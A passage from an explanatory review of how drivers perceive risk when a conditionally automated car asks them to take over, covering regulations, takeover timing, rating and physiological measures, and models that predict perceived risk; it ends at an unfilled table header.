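# Perceived risk when an automated car asks the driver to take over, and what predicts it

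## Takeover requests and what is meant by perceived risk

A conditionally automated car drives itself on certain roads under certain conditions, while the person in the driver's seat may read or watch a film. When the car reaches a limit of what it can handle, it issues a takeover request, a signal that the driver must take control again. The driver then has some seconds to look up, work out what is happening and start driving. Perceived risk is how dangerous the driver feels or judges that situation to be, and researchers usually record it as a rating. They study it mostly in driving simulators, where they can expose every participant to the same near-crash without injuring anyone.

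### Level 2 and Level 3

The car industry sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, following a standard from the engineering body SAE International. Levels 0 to 2 are driver assistance and Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving (Xinhua, *China Focus*, 2026). The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 is the important one for takeovers. A Level 2 car can steer, brake and accelerate by itself, but the driver must supervise it throughout and remains responsible for safety. United Nations Regulation No. 171 calls the systems in such cars "driver control assistance systems". Level 3 is called "conditional automation". A Level 3 car does the whole driving task within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and conditions for which the maker designed it. Inside that domain, the driver may attend to something else as long as they can respond to a takeover request.

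Many studies of perceived risk use Level 2 automation, which affects what participants are rating. In He's (2024) doctoral thesis from Delft, *Driver's perceived risk in relation to automated vehicle behaviour*, 25 people monitored a Level 2 system in a simulator as other vehicles cut in and braked hard in front of them on a motorway. After each event, they said how dangerous it had been. A yellow dashboard light would have told them to take over, but it never came on. They could brake whenever they thought it necessary, and seven did so at least once. Results like He's should be applied to takeovers with caution, because these participants watched every hazard develop, unlike a Level 3 driver who has just looked up from a phone.

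Some drivers treat Level 3 as if it were Level 2. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, put professional driving assessors from the Dutch licensing authority into real traffic jams in a "Wizard of Oz" car. The participant sat in the back with a dummy steering wheel and a live video of the road, while a hidden human driver acted as the automation. The eight assessors whose recordings were usable received 54 non-urgent and 34 urgent takeover requests, and took control another 43 times without a request. They kept scanning the traffic even while the system was nominally in control. But the experimenters had told them that monitoring the system was their main task and had asked them to think aloud, so their vigilance is weak evidence of how an ordinary owner would behave while watching a film.

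### One takeover, step by step

Suppose a Level 3 car is on a motorway at 120 km/h and its driver is watching a video on the central screen. Some way ahead, roadworks have removed the lane markings. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a systematic review of 100 articles, describes what happens next as a sequence.

When the system detects that it is approaching its limit, it issues the request, typically with a sound and a visual warning. It keeps driving in the meantime and may slow down. The driver stops watching the video, looks at the road, and moves their hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals. This physical response is close to a reflex, and two of the reviewed studies found that its duration barely changes from one situation to another. Separately, the driver has to work out which lane is free, how fast the traffic behind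 is approaching, and how far away the roadworks are. The driver then makes a first deliberate input, which researchers commonly detect as a steering movement of more than 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed past 10% of its travel. The driver changes lane or brakes, and finally settles into stable manual control. This last stage can continue well after the manoeuvre ends. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite on-road work in which drivers needed at least 15 seconds before they watched the road ahead as much as in normal manual driving.

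Takeover time runs from the request to the start of manual driving. Some researchers measure until the driver's hands reach the wheel or the driver presses a button. Liang and colleagues measure until the first deliberate input, because that is when the driver begins to control the car consciously. These different end points make published figures hard to compare. An earlier meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues discuss, found an average of 2.72 seconds, with study means ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. From manufacturers' records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars, Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds. They see the gap as a reason for caution about simulator results, though the two datasets also differ in their drivers and situations. Within studies, most people respond in a few seconds but some need far longer, so a car that allows only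 enough time for the average driver will give slower drivers too little.

### How much time the driver gets

The time budget is the time between the request and the moment the car reaches its limit or the hazard, assuming that it keeps its speed and lane. Experimenters often set it at 7 seconds. At 120 km/h that is about 233 metres of road. Liang and colleagues split the budget into two parts:

Time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

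The buffer is the time left for the manoeuvre once the driver has begun to act. The review calculated it by subtracting the takeover times observed in ten studies from the time budgets those studies recommended. The mean buffer was 6.00 seconds and the mean takeover time was 2.65 seconds, so on these figures drivers need more than twice as long to carry out the manoeuvre as to begin acting.

The six-second average is somewhat doubtful, however, because it partly reflects which budgets people chose to test. The review tabulates eleven studies, with recommended budgets between 5 and 15 seconds, and in eight of them the recommendation was at least as long as the longest budget tested. Drivers also take longer to take over when they have more time, so a quick takeover may simply mean that the driver was in a hurry. In one study in the table, mean takeover time was 2.07 seconds with a 3-second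 budget and 3.47 seconds with an 11-second one.

Liang and colleagues propose that takeover outcomes follow an inverted U as the time budget grows. With too little time, drivers overreact or crash. More time helps up to a point, after which safety hardly improves, the handover becomes inefficient, and drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. They present the curve as a qualitative pattern and describe the experiments needed to quantify it. The declining half seems harder to measure reliably, because "outcome" here mixes safety with comfort, and people differ about comfort. Older participants in one of the reviewed studies, for example, preferred 45 seconds to 15.

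### What the rules require

The main international rules for Level 3 are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The regulation took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, and an amendment in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation.

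The Regulation calls the request a "transition demand" and requires that it leave "sufficient time" for a safe return to manual driving. It sets no fixed number of seconds, and the notice depends on the event. The system must issue the request as soon as it detects an unplanned event, such as missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck, or a failure that stops it from meeting the Regulation's requirements. It must also suspend any video or game on the car's own displays, and within 4 seconds it must make the warning more insistent. If the driver still does nothing, the car may begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which brings it to a standstill, but it must wait at least 10 seconds after the request unless there is a severe failure.

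The car must thus wait at least ten seconds for the driver before it begins to stop, but the request may come less than ten seconds before a hazard. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if nobody responds. The Regulation sets a target of no more than 4 m/s² for deceleration during the stop. A car that held 130 km/h for ten seconds and then braked at that rate would need about 19 seconds and 520 metres to stop. Experiments that give the driver seven seconds therefore resemble unplanned events. Even in an unplanned event, an approved car keeps driving after the request and must brake or take evasive action if a collision is imminent. An experiment in which the automation switches off at the end of the time budget puts the driver in a harsher position than the Regulation normally permits.

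Even when there is no danger on the road, the system must request a takeover if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also do so if it detects too few signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or head movements, and the driver does not respond to a 15-second warning.

### Level 3 cars in late 2026

Very few drivers have received a takeover request in a car of their own. Mercedes-Benz began selling Level 3 cars in Germany in May 2022. Its Drive Pilot system cost $2,500 a year in the United States (Fortune, 2024). BMW followed in March 2024 with a €6,000 option for the 7 Series that worked at up to 60 km/h, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. In 2025, only Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Honda had production models with Level 3, all with limited availability, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Level 3 Autonomy in a Car Quick Facts*.

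Two of the three have since pulled back. In February, electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reported that Mercedes had shelved Drive Pilot, which by then worked at up to 95 km/h, and that BMW had dropped its system too. Both turned to Level 2 systems that the driver must supervise. In late November, BMW was still leaving Level 3 out of the facelifted 7 Series and citing weak demand, but Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that development continues.

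China is moving in the other direction, but slowly. Its industry ministry approved the country's first two Level 3 models in December 2025, and by 16 October 2026 a fleet of one of them, the Arcfox AlphaS, had covered more than 150,000 km, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese smart cars accelerate from test track to commercial competition* (2026). If a machine-written summary on the portal Sina Auto (新浪汽车, 2026) is right, private buyers cannot purchase either model; designated operators run them on set roads at up to 50 or 80 km/h. In November, Guangdong province was still urging carmakers to apply for approval and road trials, according to Gasgoo's *Guangdong Province advances L3 autonomous driving access pilots* (2026). Level 2, by contrast, is common in China, where 70.5% of new passenger cars had it in July 2026, according to Xinhua.

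### Perceived risk, and what it is not

He defines perceived risk as the level of risk that users of driving automation experience, and contrasts it with operational risk, which combines the probability of an accident with its severity. Researchers can't determine that probability from a single takeover, so they use vehicle data to estimate how close the situation came to a crash. A common measure is time to collision, the seconds until impact if both road users keep their speed and course. A car doing 100 km/h that is 44 metres behind another doing 60 km/h has a time to collision of about 4 seconds. Danger measured this way may track what the driver feels, but He considers the relationship not yet well established. For example, a driver who brakes abruptly after a request may keep a longer minimum time to collision, which counts as a better result in the vehicle data, and still find the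 experience unpleasant.

Trust in automation is the belief that a system will do its task reliably and safely, whereas perceived risk concerns a situation. He asked two separate questions after every event, one about how dangerous it had been and the other about how far the participant trusted the automation given its performance. High perceived risk need not mean low trust, since a driver might find a cut-in frightening and trust the car more for having handled it.

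Workload, the mental effort a task takes, also differs from perceived risk. Moving into a gap in slow, dense traffic can take all of a driver's attention without seeming dangerous, while the sight of a stationary truck ahead can alarm a driver who has not yet done anything. A person's general opinion of automated cars, which public surveys collect, is different too, because it is not a judgement of a particular moment. According to He, such surveys cannot show how perceived risk rises and falls with what the car and the surrounding traffic are doing.

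Perceived risk matters partly because it can influence whether people use the technology and how they respond to takeover requests. Low perceived risk goes with feeling relaxed and comfortable, and a driver who finds every takeover alarming has little reason to switch the system on. Liang and colleagues adopt the psychologist Ray Fuller's account, in which drivers judge risk by comparing what the task demands with what they can do, and adjust their behaviour to manage the risk they perceive. Misjudging the risk in either direction could therefore lead to the wrong response. Liang and colleagues report that drivers tend to overreact when the time budget is tight, especially if they are sensitive to risk, and a sudden swerve or hard braking can create a new danger. There is less direct evidence about the effects of underestimating risk. The closest example in the review is a driver who takes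 an early request for a false alarm and ignores it.

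## How perceived risk is measured

Researchers measure perceived risk by asking drivers how risky a moment felt, or by recording bodily or facial signals that should change with fear. Asking is more common and has worked better so far. But drivers' answers depend on the question's wording and timing, so a rating of 6 in one experiment may not mean the same as a 6 in another.

### Questions after the event

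The quickest method is to have drivers rate their agreement with a single statement, which takes seconds and is useful when each person takes over many times. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) asked drivers after each takeover in a simulator whether they had been "worried about being involved in a traffic accident during the takeover process", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). With only five steps, a driver who picks 5 for one takeover can't show that the next was worse. The answer also covers the whole takeover, so researchers can't tell from it whether the worry came with the warning sound or during the lane change.

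In He's Level 2 experiment, the experimenter asked aloud after each event, "How dangerous do you think was the previous event?", and participants answered with a number up to 10. This question is about danger, whereas the agreement item is about worry. Someone can judge a situation dangerous and stay calm, so the two measures could give different results for the same takeover.

Criticality scales rate how close a situation seems to getting out of hand, using numbers labelled with words. The best-known scale, which Neukum and colleagues published in 2008, runs from 0 to 10 and groups the numbers into bands: harmless, unpleasant, dangerous and, at 10, uncontrollable. The labels help people use the numbers in the same way, but they mix discomfort, at the lower end, with whether the driver could still cope, at the top.

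In *Assessing subjective criticality of take-over situations*, Roche (2021) wrote that nobody had yet validated a scale of this kind for takeovers. She put 25 drivers through the same five takeovers twice, varying the time to collision at the moment of the request across the five. Drivers rated one set on the Neukum scale and the other on the Criticality Rating Scale. Ratings on both correlated strongly with time to collision, and Roche concluded that the scales are equally valid. The correlations are good evidence that drivers notice when they have less time and can express it on either scale. They are weaker evidence that the scales measure what drivers feel, since a scale that followed time to collision perfectly would add nothing to the vehicle data. Ratings are most useful when they differ from the measured danger, and a strong correlation with time to collision can't show which scale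 works better in those cases.

### Ratings during the drive

A rating given after the event doesn't show how the feeling developed. To record that, He's study used a pressure sensor on the steering wheel, and participants were told to press harder the less safe they felt. A bar of ten lights showed how hard they were pressing, from no lights for no risk to ten for very high risk. Participants first practised by pressing to match numbers that the experimenter called out.

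The peak pressure correlated almost perfectly with the spoken rating that followed (r = 0.983). This correlation compares averages over all participants for each event, so it hides disagreement between individuals. Participants had also just watched the lights when they gave their rating out of ten, and some may have reported how many they had lit. Still, the spoken rating seems to reflect the worst moment of the event reasonably well, at least when people give it immediately.

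Continuous rating is a task, and people sometimes forget to do it. He noticed this in the simulator, and reports that the method missed many events in an on-road experiment. Van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, had a similar problem with a knob that 32 simulator passengers turned between 0 (extremely uncomfortable) and 10 (extremely comfortable). One participant misunderstood the knob in the first round, and two others moved it only at the very end of a run or not at all. Comfort is also broader than perceived risk, since a sharp corner can be unpleasant without being frightening.

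Researchers can instead ask for a rating at set moments. Van Elburg and colleagues cite a simulator comparison by Su and colleagues in which separate ratings on a smartphone were more repeatable and less biased than continuous pressing. Takeovers pose a more basic problem for continuous rating, because a driver who has just grabbed the wheel needs both hands to steer, and readings from a pressure sensor on the wheel could easily reflect a firm grip rather than fear. The continuous records described here all come from people who were supervising the car or riding in it.

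### Reconstructing a curve from 141,628 ratings

Video clips are a cheap way to collect ratings from many people, but each clip yields only one number. In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to infer from such numbers how perceived risk rose and fell. They simulated 105 motorway events, none of which included a takeover. In these events, the car ahead braked hard, another vehicle merged in front and then braked, a neighbouring vehicle changed lanes towards the automated car, or the automated car merged into dense traffic.

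In an online study in the summer of 2023, participants watched each event as a series of six-second clips, shown in order. After each clip, they rated its most dangerous moment on a slider from 0 to 10. Of the 2,341 people who started the study, 2,164 finished at a plausible speed. All had a driving licence, and their average age was 31. Each rated 16 events, or 84 clips.

That should have produced about 182,000 ratings, but the analysis used 141,628. He and colleagues dropped a person's ratings for an event if they correlated below 0.3 with the group's average pattern for it, which excluded about 22% of the ratings, a large share. This removes ratings from people who were clicking at random, but presumably also from some who felt the danger at a different point, so the remaining data will make drivers look more alike than they are.

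The reconstruction assumes that perceived risk responds to particular moments in the script, such as the moment the other car starts to brake. Each of these sets off a response with a fixed shape, a quick rise and a slower decline. In simplified form, the curve is:

Perceived risk at time t = baseline + combined responses to the scripted moments before t

The shape of the responses came from the pressure-sensor recordings of the 25 people in He's experiment. The clip ratings set their size, because the curve's peak within each clip has to match that clip's rating, within a tolerance. For example, if someone rates three successive clips 2, 7 and 4, and the car ahead brakes early in the second, the reconstructed curve starts to climb at the braking, reaches about 7 and falls to about 4 by the time the third clip begins.

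He and colleagues tested the method on nine events from the pressure-sensor data that they had not used to set the response shape. They reduced each 18-second recording to three clip maxima plus its first and last values, and reconstructed the curve from those. The typical error was 0.29 points on the ten-point scale. The rank correlation with the real recording averaged 0.72 and was statistically significant in eight of the nine events. This is a good result, but the same 25 people had supplied the response shape, and all nine events were of the type where a vehicle merges and brakes, so accuracy for the other three types is an extrapolation. He and colleagues also warn against using the curves to pinpoint when a peak occurs within a clip.

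Clips with similar peak ratings can have quite different average risk. In one clip, the automated car followed another closely throughout. The reconstructed peak was 5.41, and average risk over the six seconds was also 5.41. In another, the car ahead braked suddenly, and the peak was 5.11 but the average was only 2.78. Average risk also varied with the kind of event. Among clips rated about 4, the median average risk was 3.30 when a neighbouring vehicle changed lanes and 1.97 when a vehicle merged and braked.

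He and colleagues also calculated how evenly risk was spread over a clip. After subtracting the clip's lowest value, they divided the square of the average risk by the average of the squared risk. The result is 1 for a constant level and approaches 0 for a short spike. They left out clips where little changed. The median was 0.64 for lane changes by a neighbouring vehicle and 0.44 for merges by the automated car, so risk in the merges was concentrated in a shorter time.

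The researchers describe these differences as consistent with "duration neglect", people's tendency to give little weight to how long an episode lasted when they look back on it. But the instructions told participants to rate the most dangerous moment, which meant ignoring duration, so the results can't show that drivers would ignore it without being told to.

Finally, He and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the curves from the vehicles' movements. On events not used in training, its average error was 0.51 points, against 1.62 and 2.12 for two models based on physical formulas. They then estimated how much each input contributed to the network's predictions. When perceived risk was high and still rising, signs of conflict such as closing speed and the braking needed to avoid a crash accounted for 59% of the total, compared with 40% when risk was high and steady. Distance and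 the car's own speed contributed more as risk fell. These estimates describe how the network makes predictions, not what drivers attend to. The network was also trained on curves whose rise and fall the researchers had partly fixed in advance, so some of the differences between phases may come from the method.

### Skin, heart and pupils

Bodily signals are attractive because they can be recorded continuously without questioning the driver. Skin conductance rises when the sweat glands become active, which people can't bring about at will. But Van Elburg and colleagues point out that motion sickness and workload have much the same effect as feeling unsafe. A takeover always adds workload, so a jump in skin conductance after the request doesn't by itself indicate fear. In an older study by Taylor, cited by He, skin responses were 50 times as frequent during driving as during quiet sitting,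 but they did not vary with traffic conditions.

Van Elburg and colleagues are more optimistic and call skin conductance a reliable indicator. They trained a neural network to predict the position of the comfort knob from five seconds of data. The average error was 1.66 points with skin conductance alone, 1.33 with the car's accelerations alone, and 1.35 with both. The comparison somewhat favors the acceleration data, because every participant experienced the same few patterns of acceleration and the network could learn them. When they tested the skin-conductance network on people it had not been trained on, its predictions correlated positively with the ratings of all 14, and significantly for 11. Skin conductance therefore provides some information about the ratings, but these results don't justify measuring it instead of asking people. The recording can also fail, as in He's study, where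 the sensor gave readings within its sensitive range for only two of 25 participants.

Heart rate was a worse measure of perceived risk. In the experiment by He and colleagues, it rose after the events, but it did not rise more after the events that participants rated as riskier (r = 0.17 across 20 events, not significant). It also lagged the reconstructed risk curve by a median of 2.5 seconds, which is about as long as an average driver needs to take over.

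Pupil size changes about 0.4 seconds before the pressure-sensor ratings do. Averaged over everyone, it followed those ratings closely in most events, especially the most dangerous. The link disappeared for individuals, with a correlation of 0.03 across 397 events between how far a person's pupils widened and how much risk that person reported. Pupil size can therefore show when a group of drivers became alarmed, but it is almost no help in judging how alarmed one driver was. Speaking may also affect the pupils and heart, so five extra sessions were run without spoken ratings to look into this.

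Braking is a weak indicator of perceived risk. In the Level 2 experiment, the people who braked reported higher risk than the rest, but most participants never braked and still found some events dangerous. Braking is even less informative in a takeover, because the driver often has to brake anyway.

### Faces

Facial expressions might distinguish fear from other kinds of arousal, which sweat and pupil size can't do. Van Elburg and colleagues tested this in a moving simulator that reproduced a real car's accelerations. The car took a right-hand bend and stopped at a stop sign, either calmly or in a more "dynamic" style with harder braking. In half of the runs, a pedestrian crossed in front of it. A webcam filmed the participants, and software classified each frame as neutral or as one of six emotions. The researchers analysed faces only in the condition that caused the most discomfort, the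 dynamic style with the pedestrian.

Recordings of 24 people were usable. For 15 of them, the software detected a neutral face throughout both runs of the event. Eight of the other nine looked happy, typically after the pedestrian had crossed, and four showed surprise. Although the same participants were turning the knob towards discomfort, fear was never the dominant emotion and made up 0.19% of the total, less than any other category.

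Some of this could be measurement error. The software is known to mistake fear for sadness or surprise, the room was dark, the camera sat above eye level, and the eye-tracking glasses covered part of the face. Another program that the researchers tried labelled every face neutral, even when they made exaggerated expressions. But they also watched the videos themselves and found no visible reactions that the chosen software had missed. Two earlier studies that they cite never detected fear either. One of those covered more than 31,000 images of passengers in critical driving situations, and 94.3% of the faces were neutral. People who feel unsafe in an automated car mostly don't seem to show it on their faces, so better software probably wouldn't detect much more fear.

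The few facial reactions were weaker when the scenario was repeated. Only one participant reacted as strongly the second time, and about half of the others did not react at all. Comfort ratings hardly changed between the two runs. An experimenter who repeats a scenario to get more data and relies on facial expressions could therefore conclude that participants had stopped minding when they would still report discomfort.

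### Relief after a safe ending

Drivers rate a takeover after they know how it went, which could affect their rating. In the calm-style ride past the pedestrian, comfort dipped slightly as the car approached and then generally rose once it had stopped safely. Some participants said that the timely braking had increased their trust. A question at the end of the run might have recorded mainly their relief. Fredrickson and Kahneman, whom He and colleagues cite, showed in 1993 that people's later judgements of an unpleasant episode depend heavily on its most intense moments and its end.

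The pedestrian example is only indirect evidence about takeovers, because it involves passengers and comfort. The effect could well be stronger for drivers, who also know how well they handled the car. Suppose drivers who hear one of two warning sounds change lanes more smoothly and report less risk. That sound may have made the request less alarming, or drivers may have rated the moment as safer because it ended well. The same doubt applies when drivers rate both their own ability and the risk after the takeover, because a clumsy manoeuvre can lower the ability rating and raise the risk rating, making the two look related.

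Comparisons between studies are also less reliable because experimenters treat crashes and near-crashes differently. Three participants in He's study almost hit the vehicle in front, and one of them considered it a collision. The statistical model of perceived risk excluded all three. This is defensible for a model of ordinary close calls, but average ratings will be lower than in a study that includes crashes.

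### Likelihood and severity

A driver who rates the danger at 6 out of 10 may be thinking of a likely minor collision or an unlikely fatal one. In the pedestrian experiment, the car moved identically up to the stop whether or not the pedestrian was there. The pedestrian made no difference to comfort when the car drove in the calm style, but doubled the drop in comfort when it drove in the dynamic style.

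Van Elburg and colleagues attribute this to severity, since failing to stop is far worse when someone is crossing. The pattern fits a rule in which perceived risk is likelihood multiplied by severity. Under this rule, a worse outcome adds nothing if the car is braking so gently that a failure seems out of the question. But participants may also have thought a collision was more likely with a pedestrian on the road, because the pedestrian could stop or turn back. A single knob rating can't distinguish these explanations, but separate questions about the chance of a crash and its consequences could.

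Ranking takeover situations by combining studies can therefore be misleading. If drivers in one laboratory rate a stationary truck as riskier than drivers in another rate a row of traffic cones, the first group may have had less time to respond, or they may have considered what hitting a truck would do to them. The wording of the question adds to the problem, because asking about worry over "a traffic accident" points towards likelihood, while asking "how dangerous" lets drivers weigh both likelihood and severity.

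### Danger that everyone knows is unreal

Participants know that a simulated crash can't hurt them, which Van Elburg and colleagues give as one reason they found no fear in participants' faces. They had tried to keep people engaged by telling them, falsely, that the car might now hit the pedestrian, but this did not work on everyone. One participant gave unrealistic scores and said it was normal for a car to "nudge" a pedestrian, so the researchers excluded that person's data.

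Liang and colleagues used a simulator that does not move, and He and colleagues left their simulator's motion platform switched off, so drivers saw hard braking without feeling it. People rating video clips have even less to base their ratings on, because they cannot control the car. For this reason, He and colleagues emphasize comparisons between events and do not treat their ratings as estimates of how much risk people would perceive in a real automated car.

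Having people judge the same distances and decelerations in several settings shows directly how much the setting matters. Schneider, Rüger and colleagues (2017), in *Validity of Research Environments*, ran five experiments of this kind, using a static simulator, a moving simulator, a car on a test track and a hybrid of simulator and test-track car. They describe a trade-off with no easy solution. A test track provides real forces, but staging a critical encounter with other traffic there takes great effort and is sometimes impossible. A simulator can stage almost any encounter, but its visual and physical feedback is limited.

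Simulators may lower risk ratings more for some events than for others. The absence of real danger may matter most in the worst events, where a driver on a real road would be terrified, and simulator studies would then understate the difference between a mild takeover and a severe one. If every rating fell by the same amount, only the absolute numbers would be wrong, and comparisons within a study would still hold. Even within one setting, people adjust their use of the scale to the kind of event they are watching. He and colleagues had to ask participants separately how dangerous the four types of motorway event were relative to each other, and rescale the curves accordingly, before they could compare a 5 for hard braking with a 5 for a merge.

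## The traffic situation and the time available

Drivers give higher risk ratings when the gap to the vehicle ahead is short, when that vehicle brakes hard, and when an obstacle could do serious damage or might move. The most exact figures come from studies in which people watched the automation drive. Researchers who stage takeovers have often calculated the danger from vehicle data instead of asking drivers to rate it, so there is less evidence about perceived risk in takeovers than the number of experiments suggests.

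### Gap and braking

He, Stapel and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation*, identified what shaped the 25 participants' danger ratings in the Level 2 experiment.

The automated car was travelling at 100 km/h in the right-hand lane when a vehicle from an on-ramp passed it and pulled in 5, 15 or 25 metres ahead. As it merged, the vehicle in front of them both braked at 2, 5 or 8 m/s² to 60 km/h, so the merging vehicle had to brake too. The three gaps and three braking levels made nine events. Even the widest gap was short, since a car at 100 km/h covers 25 metres in 0.9 seconds. In a tenth event, the vehicle ahead braked hard but nobody merged. Each participant experienced all ten events twice.

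The researchers then used stepwise regression, which adds predictors one at a time and keeps those that improve the fit. With rounded numbers, their formula for the rating out of ten is:

Perceived risk = 9.38 − 2.47 × ln(smallest gap in metres) + 0.20 × braking in m/s² − 0.04 × years licensed + 0.47 for women

The model uses the logarithm of the gap, so each halving, whether from 20 metres to 10 or from 10 to 5, adds 1.7 points to perceived risk. Braking at 8 m/s² instead of 2 adds 1.2 points. Ten more years with a licence lower the rating by about 0.4 points. The estimate for women is based on only six women, so it deserves little weight. Participants rated hard braking as about equally risky whether or not the vehicle had just merged.

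The smallest gap alone explained 40% of the variation in 428 individual ratings, and all four predictors together explained 49%. The same formula explained 94% of the variation in the events' average ratings. Its typical error was 0.4 points for an average rating and 1.8 points for one person's rating. Gap and braking therefore predict a group's ranking of these events quite precisely, but predict an individual driver's ratings only roughly.

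The experiment can't show which aspect of closeness drivers respond to. He et al. got nearly as good a fit when they replaced the gap with time to collision or with time headway (the gap divided by the car's speed), because all three measures were closely correlated in these events (above 0.9).

The formula is also a poor guide to many takeovers because it does not include closing speed. Suppose a driver looks up after a request and sees a stationary truck 150 metres ahead while the car is travelling at 120 km/h. The formula gives a rating of about −3, although the car would hit the truck in 4.5 seconds.

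### A deer, a cone, a frog and a can

In *Effect of Obstacle Type and Cognitive Task on Situation Awareness*, Meteier, Capallera and colleagues (2023) asked 88 drivers about takeovers they experienced in a simulator. The drivers, whose average age was 24, rode in a Level 3 car at 53 km/h through a replica of Yosemite National Park. Each driver received four takeover requests, each seven seconds before the car would reach an obstacle. The obstacles were a deer and a frog crossing the road, and a stationary traffic cone and can. The researchers classed the deer and the cone as dangerous because of the damage they could do.

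Drivers rated how dangerous each obstacle seemed on a seven-point scale. The deer and cone averaged 4.89, and the frog and can averaged 2.48. Movement had a smaller effect, with an average of 4.21 for the two animals and 3.15 for the two objects. Movement raised ratings more for dangerous obstacles. Half of the drivers had to count backwards aloud in twos throughout the drive, which did not significantly change their ratings.

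All four obstacles had the same time to collision at the moment of the request, so something else must explain the large difference in ratings, most plausibly what a collision would do to the car and its occupants. Meteier and colleagues suggest that moving obstacles seemed more dangerous because they were unpredictable. They also point out a confound, since the moving obstacles were also the only living ones. Some drivers may simply have disliked the idea of hitting an animal.

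The experimenters told participants to take over only if they thought the obstacle could damage them or the car. Almost everyone took over for the deer (86 of 88) and the cone (87). But 61 also took over for the frog and 64 for the can, so a driver who takes control has not necessarily judged the situation dangerous. The takeover request alone may prompt many people to act.

### Other traffic around the car

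Both experiments presented one hazard at a time, mostly straight ahead. Yang, Huang and Hu (2025), in *Research on a Driver's Perceived Risk Prediction Model Considering Traffic Scene Interaction*, used busier scenes. They showed 42 people about 24 minutes of real driving footage on three screens, with a small rear view at the top. The participants pressed a key from 0 to 4 to rate the risk as it changed. They had held a licence for about two years on average, and none was driving or expecting to take over.

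For each moment, Yang and colleagues calculated the threat in front, behind and on either side from the speed, position and type of the other road users. The threat in front had the clearest effect on ratings. The car's own acceleration and the threats on the left and right also had significant effects. The effects of the car's speed, the threat from behind and the number of vehicles were not significant (p ≈ 0.09 for each), and neither was the effect of the number of pedestrians.

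Yang and colleagues conclude that gentler acceleration may reduce perceived risk more than a lower speed would. Their participants saw the acceleration but did not feel it, so the effect could be stronger in a moving car. But cars often brake because of a problem ahead, and the ratings may partly reflect that problem.

They also trained a neural network to predict the ratings. It scored 0.895 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.949 when they sorted people into four groups by age, gender, experience and driving style and trained a separate network for each. Information about the viewers therefore improved the predictions, even though everyone watched the same footage.

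There is little direct evidence on whether dense traffic makes a takeover feel riskier. The weak result for the number of vehicles comes from video. The experiments on traffic density that Meteier and colleagues cite are about how well people took over, which was worse in denser traffic.

### Perceived risk as the difficulty of avoiding a crash

A formula fitted to one kind of event can't be expected to work for another. He, Happee and Wang (2023), in *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles*, tried to build a more general one from Fuller's theory that the feeling of risk reflects how difficult the driving task is. They measure the difficulty by how much the car would have to change its velocity to avoid a collision. The model is called PCAD, for "potential collision avoidance difficulty", and in outline it is:

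Perceived risk = avoidance difficulty × speed weight

The model takes as inputs the position, velocity, acceleration and size of the driver's car and of one other road user. It first checks whether the two are on a collision course. Pilots know there is a risk of collision if another aircraft gets closer while staying at the same place in their field of view. Cars are wide, so the model checks the corners. If the left edge of the other vehicle drifts left while its right edge drifts right and the distance shrinks, the vehicle is "looming".

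The model then finds the smallest change in speed or direction that would stop the looming. The size of that change, in metres per second, is the avoidance difficulty, which is zero if the vehicle isn't looming.

Before doing this, the model adjusts both velocities to reflect what a driver might perceive. A vehicle that is braking counts as slightly slower than it is. Each vehicle also gets an "imaginary velocity" towards the other, which represents what the other driver might suddenly do and how imprecisely the driver's own car might respond. Finally, the speed weight raises the result at higher speeds, because a crash would be worse:

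Speed weight = (own speed / reference speed)^α

He and colleagues illustrate the avoidance difficulty with a car doing 60 km/h that is 50 metres behind another doing 30 km/h. Slowing to the other car's speed would take a change of 8.3 m/s. Steering around it takes a much smaller change. The car behind would reach the other in six seconds, and if both are 1.8 metres wide, it has to move 1.8 metres sideways in that time. That requires a sideways speed of 0.3 m/s, so the avoidance difficulty is 0.3. With the reference speed of 100 km/h and the α of 0.52 used for the merging events, the speed weight is 0.77 and perceived risk is 0.23. If the gap were only 10 metres, the car would need a sideways speed of about 1.5 m/s, and perceived risk would be about 1.1, nearly five times as high.

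The example leaves out the imaginary velocity, which matters most when two cars travel at the same speed. Without it, the avoidance difficulty in that case is zero at any distance, yet tailgating at 60 km/h feels risky. If the driver allows for the car ahead suddenly losing 3 m/s, the difficulty becomes 0.1 m/s at 50 metres and 0.5 m/s at 10 metres, so the shorter gap counts as riskier.

These results are in metres per second, whereas drivers rate risk in points. He and colleagues therefore rescaled both the model's output and each participant's ratings to run from 0 to 10. This comparison tests whether the model predicts which events a person will find worse, but not whether it predicts how high that person's ratings will be overall.

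### How well the model works

He and colleagues tested PCAD on 414 ratings from the merging experiment and 2,496 from an obstacle experiment by Kolekar and colleagues. In the obstacle experiment, a stationary object suddenly appeared at one of 77 positions ahead of a simulated car travelling at 90 km/h, and the participant had to steer around it. The paper describes these drives as manual driving in one place and as takeovers from automation in another, so it's unclear how well the results apply to takeovers.

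The comparison included three other models. One was the regression formula from the merging experiment, with only gap and braking as inputs. The other two were "risk fields", which multiply the likelihood of a collision at each point around the car by how severe the collision would be. One of these, the probabilistic version, also accounts for uncertainty about how other vehicles will move. The table gives the share of variation in average ratings that each model explained. The last two columns show the results when the researchers tuned each model on one set of data and tested it on the other.

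| Model | Merging | Obstacles | Tuned on obstacles, tested on merging | Tuned on merging, tested on obstacles |
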